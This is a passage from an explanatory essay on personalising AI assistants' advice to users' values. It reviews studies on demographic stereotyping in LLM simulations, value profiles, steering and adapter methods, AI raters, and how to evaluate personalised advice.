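Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether demographic details help a model represent individuals or only their groups. They used 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey of 2017–2022 and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, they had no information about the person. In the second, they had a list of the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the third, a conversation about careers or investments replaced the list.

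The researchers measured alignment by correlating a model's 55 answers with each person's answers and averaging the correlations over all 1,000 people. For GPT-5.1, alignment rose from 0.584 without information to 0.613 with the list. Five of the seven models improved, and those that started lowest gained the most.

Their second measure is the homogenisation rate, the share of people whose simulated answers lie closer to their group's centroid (the median answer to each question) than their own answers do. For a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues compared each person with someone else from the same group. The other person was closer to the centroid about half the time, as expected. When GPT-5.1 was given a demographic list, its simulated answers were closer for 80.8 per cent of people.

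| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, list | Alignment, conversation | Homogenisation, list | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
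| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

The conversation columns average the two topics. To check that demographics caused the pull, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. In five models, the real labels gave a significantly higher rate than the shuffled ones for all six traits. They conclude that the models gain accuracy by reducing people to typical members of their groups. They recommend that assistants keep a history of conversations with each user instead of storing demographic labels, because the rate fell in all seven models when a conversation replaced the list.

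### What the homogenisation rate measures

The rate is easiest to judge on a small example. Suppose a survey has two questions with answers from 1 to 5, the group's centroid is (3, 3), and a woman in the group answers (1, 5). The distance between two sets of answers is

distance = √(difference on question 1² + difference on question 2²)

so she lies √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 from the centroid. The table shows three models trying to predict her answers.

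| Simulated answers | Distance from the centroid | Distance from her answers | Counted as homogenised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.41 | 1.41 | Yes |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2.83 | Yes |
| (5, 1) | 2.83 | 5.66 | No |

The rate measures where an answer lies relative to the group, not how close it is to the person's own answer. The model that answers (2, 4) gets the direction of her difference from the group right on both questions, and its answers are half as far from hers as the group average is. The rate still puts it in the same category as the model that repeats the average. The third model is as wrong as the scale permits, but the rate does not count it.

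The task itself also partly explains a high homogenisation rate. Suppose half of a group answers 2 to a question and half answers 4, and a model is given only a person's group membership. If it always guesses 3, it is off by one every time, so its average squared error is 1. If it guesses 2 or 4 at random, it is right half the time and off by two the other half, so its average squared error is 2. The most accurate guess from demographics alone is therefore close to the group average, and a model that always gave that average would have a homogenisation rate near 100 per cent.

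The 50 per cent baseline corresponds to copying the answers of a random group member, which is a worse way to predict an individual. This baseline is the right target for simulating a whole population, which requires the full range of opinions, but not for advising one person.

Some of Zhong and colleagues' other results support this reading. In a small additional test, they gave GPT-5.1 the demographic list together with short statements of the person's real values, taken from her survey answers, such as that she strongly valued family. The rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent, although information about an individual should make a model treat her more as an individual. The researchers suggest that the model used the statements as further clues to her group. The statements may also have removed some wild errors, moving the answers closer to both the person and the centroid. An alignment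 figure for this test might have shown which explanation is right, but the researchers do not give one.

The conversations are weaker evidence for individuality than they look. GPT-5 wrote them by playing a user with the listed demographic traits, so it made up any personal details, which may not fit the real respondent. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, aligned less well with the respondent when given a conversation than when given no information. Their answers had moved away from the group without moving closer to the person. Qwen2.5-72B, which homogenised most in this condition, also had the best alignment. The instructions also differed, because models had to tailor an answer to the user when given the list, but answer as if they were the user when given the conversation. In a further check on 80 real conversations, three of four models moved away from the group centroids,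 but the check did not compare their answers with what those people thought.

The alignment scores also have a weakness. They correlate answers across questions, so a model can score well just by predicting which answers are common everywhere, as the earlier example of Lena, Omar and Ruth showed.

A measure that Zhong and colleagues treat as secondary gives better evidence of stereotyping. A model making the best possible guess would reproduce the real differences between groups, but five of the seven models exaggerated them by between 3 and 77 per cent, which is stereotyping in the ordinary sense of the word. GPT-5.1 slightly understated the differences. Qwen2.5-7B is another clear case of stereotyping, because the demographic list pulled its answers towards the group and made them less accurate.

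To check whether a system captures how a person differs from their group, a builder can use the same correction as for Lena, Omar and Ruth, but subtract the group's average instead of everyone's. The model that answered (2, 4) would then get credit for what it inferred, while a model that only repeated the group average would get none.

### Personalising, role-playing and forecasting

Models answer differently depending on what they are supposed to do with an identity. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. In one version the user said where they were from. In another the model had to answer as if it came from that country, and in a third it had to predict how someone from there would answer.

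The researchers measured the gap between each model's answer and the real spread of answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each version narrowed the gap, compared with asking the model the same question in English without mentioning a country.

| Model | Personalising ("I am from…") | Role-playing | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
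| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting came closest to the survey for every model except Claude, for which the versions hardly differed. It closed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's gap of 0.343. The gains were largest on religion, and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They were smaller in Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models needed to adjust their answers less and more selectively. In all three of these countries, GPT-5.4's forecasts narrowed the gap slightly, by 0.010 to 0.025, while Qwen's moved away from the survey answers.

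The low scores for personalising are not necessarily a fault. A user who mentions that she is from Jordan has not asked the model to express the average Jordanian's opinions, and she may have moved abroad because she disagreed with them. Even a perfect forecast of those opinions would describe her country rather than her. Like a user's own impression of her community, a forecast can help with questions about other people, but the builder should keep it out of her profile.

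### How much traits add to what people say themselves

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with information specific to each person. Instead of using a questionnaire, they had a language model take some of a person's past ratings, such as which comments she considered toxic, and write a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained one version of the second model on profiles, one on demographics and one on the past ratings themselves.

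They scored each version by how much more probability it gave to the person's real ratings than a model with no information about her did. Past ratings helped most. In all four large datasets, the best profiles, each only a few lines of text, preserved more than 70 per cent of the useful information in those ratings. Demographics, available for three of the four, added little to predictions about hate speech and toxicity but a lot to predictions of Americans' political opinions. However, the demographic details in that last dataset included political affiliation, which is itself close to a political opinion.

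Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few groups by the content of their profiles. For political opinions, this largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the profiles had been written without access to anyone's affiliation. For toxicity, the groups differed in how easily they took offence but had almost the same demographic make-up, so sorting people by demographics would have missed the difference.

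These profiles were tested on the same kind of ratings they were written from, an advantage a questionnaire lacks. The result therefore does not show that Schwartz scores would work better than demographics for career advice. When tested on unrelated questions, Peng and colleagues' digital twins were hardly more accurate with 500 answers than with 14 demographic details. Demographics also helped in Sorensen and colleagues' tests, where the best predictions generally came from combining them with a profile.

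Defenders of demographic inference can also argue that most studies use traits too crudely, because nationality or age alone may reveal little, while a combination of many traits could reveal much more. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) described respondents to the World Values Survey by 11 traits, including religion, income, occupation, marital status and language. It trained small models to reason step by step from these traits to a person's answers on 16 questions about values. The best model chose the right answer 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.1 per cent for the much larger DeepSeek-v3.2 and 48.5 per cent for GPT-4o. It was also 5.3 percentage points more accurate than its untrained version in countries absent from its training data, so it had learned more than a list of national averages.

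This is real evidence that combinations of traits predict values, but the way Zhu and colleagues prepared their data weakens it. If people with the same 11 traits gave different answers to a question, the researchers dropped those answers, and they took the main test from the data that remained. They describe this as keeping only cases of high consensus, but it also removed some of the hardest cases. Only 32.8 per cent of the samples shared a full set of traits with any other. The remaining two thirds had no match to compare with, so the filter could not establish whether those people belonged to groups that agree.

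Zhu and colleagues' model was also least accurate on the questions that divide people most (the correlation between the spread of answers and accuracy was −0.857), where users would benefit most from personalised advice. They acknowledge that their 11 traits describe social roles, not individuals with their own personalities and experiences.

### Who bears the errors

Every method of guessing makes mistakes, and a wrong guess about the daughter's values can harm her whatever the guess is based on. If an assistant assumes from her religion that she will want to stay, it may never mention that she could ask for a later start date. This objection is about accuracy, and a builder can meet it by making the assistant guess better or ask her.

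Another objection is that asking a model to answer as a member of a demographic group can make it less accurate for minority groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive various texts were, and compared the results with ratings by 971 people. They then told each model to judge from the perspective of a particular group. In models trained to follow instructions, this moved ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, so the average over all groups showed little change. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and describing people by two traits at once made it worse.

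One of their examples shows how a demographic label can hide disagreement within a group. Four women had rated an angry comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one gave it a middle rating and one found it very offensive. When told to judge as a woman, Llama 70B put 84 per cent of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four raters are too few to represent women's opinions, but the model almost eliminated the disagreement among these four.

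Average accuracy can rise while accuracy for a minority of users falls. If demographic details raise accuracy by 2 percentage points for 900 users and lower it by 10 points for the other 100, the average rises by 0.8 points, and a builder who looks only at the average will see an improvement. Within a demographic group, a guess near the group's average is most wrong about the people who differ most from it, such as a devout student at a mostly secular university or a secular daughter in a devout town.

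### Treating someone as an individual

Some people would object to an assistant's guess even if it were right. Suppose it infers from the daughter's gender that she puts family first, and she does. She may still feel that the assistant was not responding to her. Philosophers describe this as a failure to treat someone as an individual, but they disagree about what treating someone as an individual requires.

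Treating people as individuals cannot require a ban on generalisations. The Danish political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *We Are All Different* (2011) that even seemingly personal evidence relies on them. A high score for achievement is evidence of how the daughter would weigh the job only because people with such scores tend to weigh jobs in a certain way. On his account, using group statistics is compatible with treating people as individuals, as long as one also uses the other relevant information that is reasonably available. An assistant that has her questionnaire but follows her age and sex instead fails this test. One that has only her age and sex might pass, although it could usually get more information by asking.

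In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. On his view, this requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has used that capacity, and not treating her future choices as though her group had already made them for her. The daughter's 20 years of career decisions are evidence of this kind, unlike her sex. Eidelson's view also explains why it would be wrong for an assistant to predict that she would stay and draft a refusal before she had decided.

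The two views can be compared on a problem that arises whenever a questionnaire is imperfect. Statisticians have known since the 1920s that the best estimate of a person's true score mixes her own score with her group's average, in proportions that depend on the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.7 within each group,

best estimate = 0.7 × own score + 0.3 × group average

Suppose two users both score 5 on tradition, but one belongs to a group that averages 4 and the other to a group that averages 3. The best estimates of their true scores are 4.7 and 4.4. Over many users, these estimates will be more accurate than the raw scores, but two people who gave identical answers now have different profiles because they belong to different groups.

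Lippert-Rasmussen's account seems to allow this, since the estimate uses all the available information. Eidelson's might allow it too, because each user's own answers still count for most of the result. But the user whose score has dropped to 4.4 could fairly ask why her word counts for less than her neighbour's. The builder can avoid much of the dispute by asking more questions. Twice as many questions of the same quality would raise reliability to about 0.82 and cut the group's share of the estimate from 30 to 18 per cent.

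People also judge who represents them more by shared views than by shared demographics. When Kalayci and colleagues asked British respondents which of two strangers would better represent them in a citizens' assembly, a shared political party mattered more than a shared age, gender, ethnicity or region. For an assembly on climate change, a shared level of concern about the climate also mattered more than these traits. Sorensen and colleagues argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse on reflection, because people can at least partly choose their values but cannot choose where they are born or how rich their parents are. This difference is a matter of degree, because upbringing also shapes values, as in the case of the daughter whose family always told her that daughters do not leave.

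### When the person cannot be asked

Doctors have debated a similar choice of evidence for unconscious patients who have left no instructions. In many countries, doctors ask the family what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a review of studies that compared relatives' predictions with patients' own answers, found that the relatives were right 68 per cent of the time.

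Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor" in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various conditions, and find which traits, such as age, sex or religion, are associated with which wishes. When a patient could not speak for herself, the predictor would estimate what someone like her would want, and her family and doctors could take the estimate into account.

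Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, compares this to a puzzle in law. If one company owns 80 per cent of the buses in a town, many people think a court should not hold it liable for an accident on that figure alone, even though the company probably owned the bus. Sharadin argues that anyone who accepts this should also worry about deciding a patient's treatment from facts about people who resemble her. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) reply in *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor* that such objections do not justify rejecting a tool that could give more patients the treatment they would have chosen. A patient who would have refused a ventilator presumably cares more about not being put on one than about how her doctors predicted her refusal.

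Others want to replace demographic evidence with personal evidence. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggest training a language model on material from the patient, such as her emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions. This would meet Eidelson's demand much better, since the prediction would draw on how she had lived and what she had said. But it also requires access to her private messages, which she did not write as medical instructions. A joke about never wanting to be "kept alive by a machine" could count towards a decision about her life. The weak results for digital twins on unfamiliar questions also showed that a large personal record does not guarantee accuracy.

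The case for demographic prediction is strongest here because the patient cannot answer, a decision is urgent and the alternative is a relative's guess. None of this applies to the daughter. The assistant can ask her what matters most to her, and her decision about the job offer can wait a few minutes. A builder who infers her values from her identity saves her a few questions, which is a much weaker justification than having no other way to find out.

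### Why ignoring identity is not neutral

Defenders of demographic conditioning argue that a model told nothing about users' identities already fits some people better than others, so giving the same default to every user without a questionnaire may not be as safe as a builder might think. Occhipinti and colleagues found this uneven fit in all 23 of their models. Without demographic information, the models most closely matched the ratings of White and university-educated people.

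Commercial models show a similar pattern in Europe. Wightman and colleagues put about 45 of the European Social Survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, without describing any user. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and more educated respondents, and further from those of religious people. Muslims had the lowest agreement with the models of any social group in the study. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was about 0.05 lower for Muslims than for Protestants, and about 0.09 lower for Bulgarians than for Swedes. These gaps are modest compared with the differences between individuals, but they go in the same direction in most models, so a user poorly served by one assistant can't expect much better from another.

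The reply is correct that silence about identity does not produce neutrality. A Muslim user who skips the questionnaire gets advice from a model whose answers resemble those of well-off Protestants more than her own. But that doesn't mean the builder should tell the model she is Muslim. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, naming the group made the fit worse for the minorities whose fit was already poorest. And in Wightman and colleagues' data, country and 15 social traits together explained only 28 to 43 per cent of the variation in how well a model's answers matched an individual's, so even a perfect adjustment for each group would leave most of the mismatch in place.

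Demographic information is more useful for checking a system than for steering it. A builder can ask volunteers for their age, religion and education, withhold these details from the model, and compare how well the default advice suits each group. Sorensen and colleagues, who otherwise prefer value profiles, support collecting demographics for this purpose. If the default suits secular graduates best, the builder can change it for everyone, for example by having the assistant present the case for both options when it knows nothing about the user's priorities.

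A user who won't answer 57 questions may still answer three. The assistant could show the daughter a few portraits that bear on her decision, such as a person devoted to family and a person who values success, and ask which is more like her. If the builder starts from a guess based on her group, the assistant should tell her that it is a guess and drop it once she has answered.

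## Using a profile to shape an AI's answers, and testing the result

After the daughter fills in the questionnaire, an assistant still has to work out which of her 19 scores are relevant to the job offer and how they should change its advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a system that does both and tested how closely its answers matched the profiles it received.

They needed questions that set values against each other. They formed 132 pairs of values from different higher-order groups, such as achievement and benevolence–caring, and had OpenAI's models write about a dozen first-person dilemmas for each pair, with a short answer defending each side. Three models checked that the two sides conflicted and that both were defensible. The final set has 1,501 scenarios, most of which the researchers used to develop the system. For the main test, they combined 132 unused scenarios, one per pair,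 with the 152 profiles they had chosen from 959 Americans to be dissimilar, which gave 20,064 answers for each method of personalisation.

### Choosing the values for a question

The system first passes the question to a classifier, a language model with instructions to rate how relevant each of the 19 values is. A central value gets 1, a partly relevant one 0.5 and an irrelevant one 0. The system then multiplies each rating by the user's mean-centred score:

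result = user's centred score × relevance

The two values with the highest results guide the answer. If every value gets a 0, as with a request to convert miles to kilometres, the system does not personalise the answer.

The table applies this to the daughter and to Nadia, an environmental campaigner with the same job offer and a sick father of her own. All the numbers are invented.

| Value | Relevance | Daughter's score | Daughter's result | Nadia's score | Nadia's result |
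|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Achievement | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Power–resources | 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Self-direction–action | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Universalism–nature | 0 | +1.4 | 0 | +1.7 | 0 |
| The other 14 values | 0 | various | 0 | various | 0 |

For the daughter, the system picks caring and achievement. It rightly ignores her concern for nature, which has her highest score but nothing to do with the job. Making her own decisions also matters more to her than either chosen value, but the system leaves it out because the classifier rated it only half relevant. With a rating of 1, it would have come first and displaced achievement. The selection therefore depends heavily on a coarse relevance rating that takes no account of who is asking. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation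 can make different values relevant for different people.

The two chosen values also favour opposite decisions. The instructions to the model list these values without their scores, so they leave out how much more the daughter cares about her father than about success.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh stop at two values partly because adding more values to a small model's internal activity weakened the effect of each and made the text less coherent. They also cite *EVALUESTEER* (2025) as evidence that irrelevant preferences interfere. That test gave AI graders about 200 statements describing a user's values and checked whether they could find the relevant ones when choosing between two answers. However, it kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant information, so a longer profile could not have improved that model's choices.

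### When no relevant value ranks high

The formula fails for Nadia. She rates all four relevant values below her own average, so their results are negative. The 15 irrelevant values all get zero, which is higher, so they tie for first place. The assistant could end up advising her about her father on the basis of environmental protection, or even of an irrelevant value that she ranks near the bottom, because multiplying by zero removes the differences between her scores. If a user rates only one relevant value above her average, the irrelevant values tie for second place.

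The paper's appendix describes the chosen values as "scenario-relevant", which suggests that the software discards irrelevant values before ranking the rest. But neither the appendix nor the formula includes such a rule, so anyone implementing the formula would have to add one.

Discarding irrelevant values does not fully solve the problem. The system would then pick caring and self-direction for Nadia. Self-direction would rank above achievement, even though it is less relevant and she cares about it less, because halving its negative score brings it closer to zero. The instructions would also state that she "STRONGLY values" both caring and self-direction, when she rates both below her average. People with one or two dominant values are probably most at risk of these errors, since a few very high scores push most of their other scores below their average.

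A builder could name only values that are both relevant and above the user's average, even if that leaves one or none. If none qualify, the assistant can ask Nadia what matters to her in this decision. Alternatively, the system could compare the relevant values only with one another. This would show that Nadia ranks caring above achievement, which the system could describe as a mild priority instead of a strong one.

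### Three ways of applying the chosen values

**Prompting** puts the values into the model's instructions. The prompt names and briefly defines the two chosen values, and includes an instruction to make the recommendation consistent with them. It also lists up to two relevant values that the user rates below her average, which the model should give less priority.

**Activation steering** changes the model's internal activity while it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. For each value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the model on about 137 pairs of short answers, one expressing the value and one not, and calculated the direction in which the activations differed. When a user asks a question, the system adds the directions for her two values to the activations in the middle and later layers, without changing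 the model itself.

Too strong an intervention can damage the text. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version with a gate that keeps the intervention as small as possible. It reports control over ten basic values without a loss of fluency, even when the prompt worked against the intended value. Resisting the prompt in this way helps when the prompt is malicious, but a personal assistant should still let the daughter's current words override an old profile.

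**Trained add-ons**, known as LoRA adapters, are small sets of extra numbers used alongside the original model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one for each value on pairs of answers, making the model more likely to give the answer that expressed the value. The first add-ons, trained on short answers, produced replies too brief to discuss the trade-offs, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand the examples.

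Steering and add-ons both assume that the effects of two values add up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that opposing values may partly cancel out, which is a risk for the daughter, whose two values are caring and achievement. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, whereas prompting works with any model. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since all the experiments together took about $900 and 24 hours on a graphics processor.

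### How closely the answers matched the profiles

GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer reflected each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of these ratings with the order of the user's own scores, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. The correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. If three values are relevant and an answer swaps the user's second and third, the correlation is 0.5. Another model, GPT-4o, rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

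| What the model received | Rank correlation | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Add-ons alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
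| Add-ons and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Every version that used the profile helped, while demographic details made almost no difference. A model given no information about the user scores only 0.131, so most of the 0.522 must come from the profile rather than from priorities that everyone shares. But 0.522 is only about as good as the swapped order in the example. The overlap between the user's top relevant value and the value the answer stressed most rose from 0.22 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the best method often stressed something else.

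Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that selecting values works better than supplying the whole profile. But when they removed the lower-priority values from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. Naming a user's top two values therefore helped only when the prompt also told the model which relevant values to give lower priority.

The main pattern held for two other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the correlation was 0.064 without a profile, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with selected values. On Qwen3-8B, a prompt with selected values reached 0.541 by itself, close to that model's best result of 0.593. Steering and add-ons may therefore help less on models that follow instructions well.

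Some users benefited much less than others. With the best method, the correlation was 0.57 for users who put caring first, 0.43 for those who put achievement first and 0.41 for those who put control over people first. The full profile hardly helped the last group (0.04). This fits Poole and Jahanbakhsh's suspicion that training makes models favour caring and cautious answers, which would put ambitious users like Ben at a disadvantage.

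### What happened to the reasoning

The best-matching method lowered the rated quality of reasoning by more than half a point, and steering combined with prompting lowered it by 0.83 points. In the residency scenario, where the user also helps her neighbours and her sister, the combined method gave a contradictory answer. It warned that the residency might mean missing a chance to create something with impact, then recommended the residency for the sake of that chance.

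Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the AI judge gave lower scores partly because it penalised values it did not favour. They had 52 people rate some of the same answers. The average human rating fell from 4.10 without a profile to 3.88 with the best method, while the AI judge's fell from 3.97 to 3.41. The smaller fall in human ratings supports their explanation, although individual raters agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). The raters did not see any steered answers, which had the lowest scores.

 

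In the residency scenario, the AI also misstated the user's situation. She had written that others could take over her duties, but only in a scramble and with some real harm. In the answer based on her selected values, the AI wrote that arrangements seemed to be in place. A profile should change how much weight the neighbours' needs receive without changing the facts about them. One example cannot show how common this fault is, but a user who wants to go would have little reason to notice it.

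### Who scored the answers

OpenAI's models wrote the scenarios, labelled the values in them and scored the answers. The correlations therefore mainly show that when one model was told to stress certain values, another model detected those values in its text. If both models get a value wrong in the same way, the score will not show the error. The add-ons are most exposed to this problem because they were trained on answers that GPT-4o had expanded, on scenarios much like those in the test. The scoring also covers only values labelled as relevant, so an answer's score does not drop if it leaves out a value that the labelling missed.

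Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked the value ratings against those of human readers. Fifty-one people read answers written with and without selected values in the prompt, and rated on a six-point scale how much each answer emphasised particular values.

| Values rated | No profile | Selected values in the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two chosen values | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
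| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The rise is encouraging because it occurred only where it should, but it is small. The ordinary answers already expressed the chosen values fairly strongly, and many users might not notice the difference. Readers did not rate the stronger methods, so we don't know how those methods affect people. The AI's ratings agreed moderately with the readers' ratings (correlation 0.48).

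No one asked users whether the advice represented them. Both groups of human raters had filled in the PVQ, but the researchers told them to set their own values aside. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a user's verdict would mix up the values in an answer with its other qualities. That is a reasonable concern, since PRISM-X's real users gave higher ratings to flattering answers. But it is a reason to design the question carefully rather than leave users out. Without them, the test covers only whether the answers match the profile. The average of 0.522 also doesn't apply to Americans in general, because the researchers had picked dissimilar profiles.

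### Readers who see different values in the same text

People disagree about which values a text expresses, which would be a problem for even a perfectly designed rater. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans, tested their grasp of the value definitions, and had them rate the values in 5,211 social media posts. Two people's ratings of the same post had an average correlation of only 0.201. This measure exaggerates disagreement, because most values are absent from most posts and small differences among the many low ratings can greatly change how the values rank. It is still useful for comparing raters.

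| Compared with an individual reader's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that readers agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

Two readers found different values in a post in which an American football player thanked a teacher from his schooldays. One saw caring and dependability because the player was thanking someone who had inspired him, while the other saw achievement because the story was about his success. Caring was among the values readers disagreed about most. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The daughter and an AI rater could therefore read the same advice and disagree about whether it puts her father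 first.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh defend AI raters by citing *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), an earlier study that Jahanbakhsh worked on. On posts with at least four human ratings, the AI's typical error in predicting the average rating was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for an individual person. But predicting the average rating is a different task from reading a text as a particular user would. If two people rate the caring in an answer at 0 and two rate it at 6, an AI that rates it at 3 matches the average exactly but is three points away from every person's rating.

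AI raters also make systematic mistakes. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models which of Schwartz's original ten values was the main one in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models gave the expected answer 68 per cent of the time and included it in their top three 89 per cent of the time. They mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9 per cent of cases. A classifier that made this error would treat a question about fairness to strangers as one about looking after friends, and would then apply the wrong score from the user's profile. Two human readers chose the same value for only 62 per cent of the texts, so some of the models' errors come from ambiguous texts. The texts were probably easier than most, though, because the researchers kept only those on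 which two AI models had agreed.

A system can partly learn how an individual interprets text. The adjusted model in Epstein and colleagues' study needed only 25 extra ratings from each person. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B examples of how a person had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of other texts. With ten examples, the model's score for predicting which values that person would see in a text rose from 0.22 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study had only five readers and 50 texts, but it suggests that a builder could ask users to label a few sample answers to adjust the rater.

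### Checks for a sound evaluation

Before any user sees the system, a builder can test the selection step by running profiles like Nadia's and completely flat ones, then checking which values are selected. Another easy test is to keep the question fixed and change only the profile. The emphasis and recommendation may change between answers, but the facts the user supplied should not. Using raters from more than one company would make shared misunderstandings easier to detect.

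The evaluation should then ask the people whose profiles the system used. In a small study by Yun and colleagues, 20 participants rated how much AI-written answers to questions about wealth, community and their personal lives sounded like them, without knowing how the AI had produced each one. On a scale from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"), answers based on a participant's own PVQ scores averaged 73, those based on their chat history 77, impersonal ones 51, and ones written for a person with opposite values 35. These figures may not carry over to an assistant, because the answers were opinions in the participant's voice, not advice, and the participants were all in their twenties.

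The comparison with a wrong profile is worth copying because it largely addresses Poole and Jahanbakhsh's concern about users' verdicts. If the daughter prefers advice based on her own profile to equally polished advice based on a stranger's, style alone is unlikely to explain her preference. She should say which answer weighs the considerations as she would and, separately, which gives better advice, since she may want an adviser who disagrees with her.

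The evaluation should also score the recommendation and the reasons separately. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rater combines them, so an answer can score better by giving reasons the user favours, even if the recommendation stays the same. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of 121 people in the United States and Britain. They used each person's PVQ scores to work out which option that person's values favoured in eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For someone who put caring above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because turning up shows care. A second recommended it because it would help the person's reputation. A third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

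| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Her values, but the opposite decision | 40% |
| Her values and the decision they favoured | 31% |
| Another value, but the decision hers favoured | 29% |

Participants may have liked hearing a case for the other side in terms they accepted. But Park and colleagues inferred from the profile which decision each participant favoured, so some may have preferred the other option all along. This is quite plausible, because Yao and colleagues found that PVQ scores barely predict how people rank values on concrete questions. An evaluation should therefore record what users are inclined to do before they read any advice.

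Testing should also cover each task the assistant will perform. When Park and colleagues asked about new, hypothetical tasks, participants rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of cases for consultation, 27 per cent for drafting a message and 38 per cent for acting on their behalf. Participants with the most pronounced priorities were the most likely to refuse a consultation or a draft, although their profiles give a system the most information to use.

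A random sample of users would show how well the system serves people on average, and a separate sample of unusual users would show whom it fails. Neither sample has to be very large. Park and colleagues calculated that 75 to 100 people would be enough to detect a modest difference between two advisers if each person rated both. Real requests for personal advice are harder to find. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found only 92 in a sample of 10,000 chatbot requests. A builder could instead recruit people facing a decision, and ask them again a few weeks later whether the advice gave their priorities the right weight.

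## Handling conflicts between values, within one person and between people

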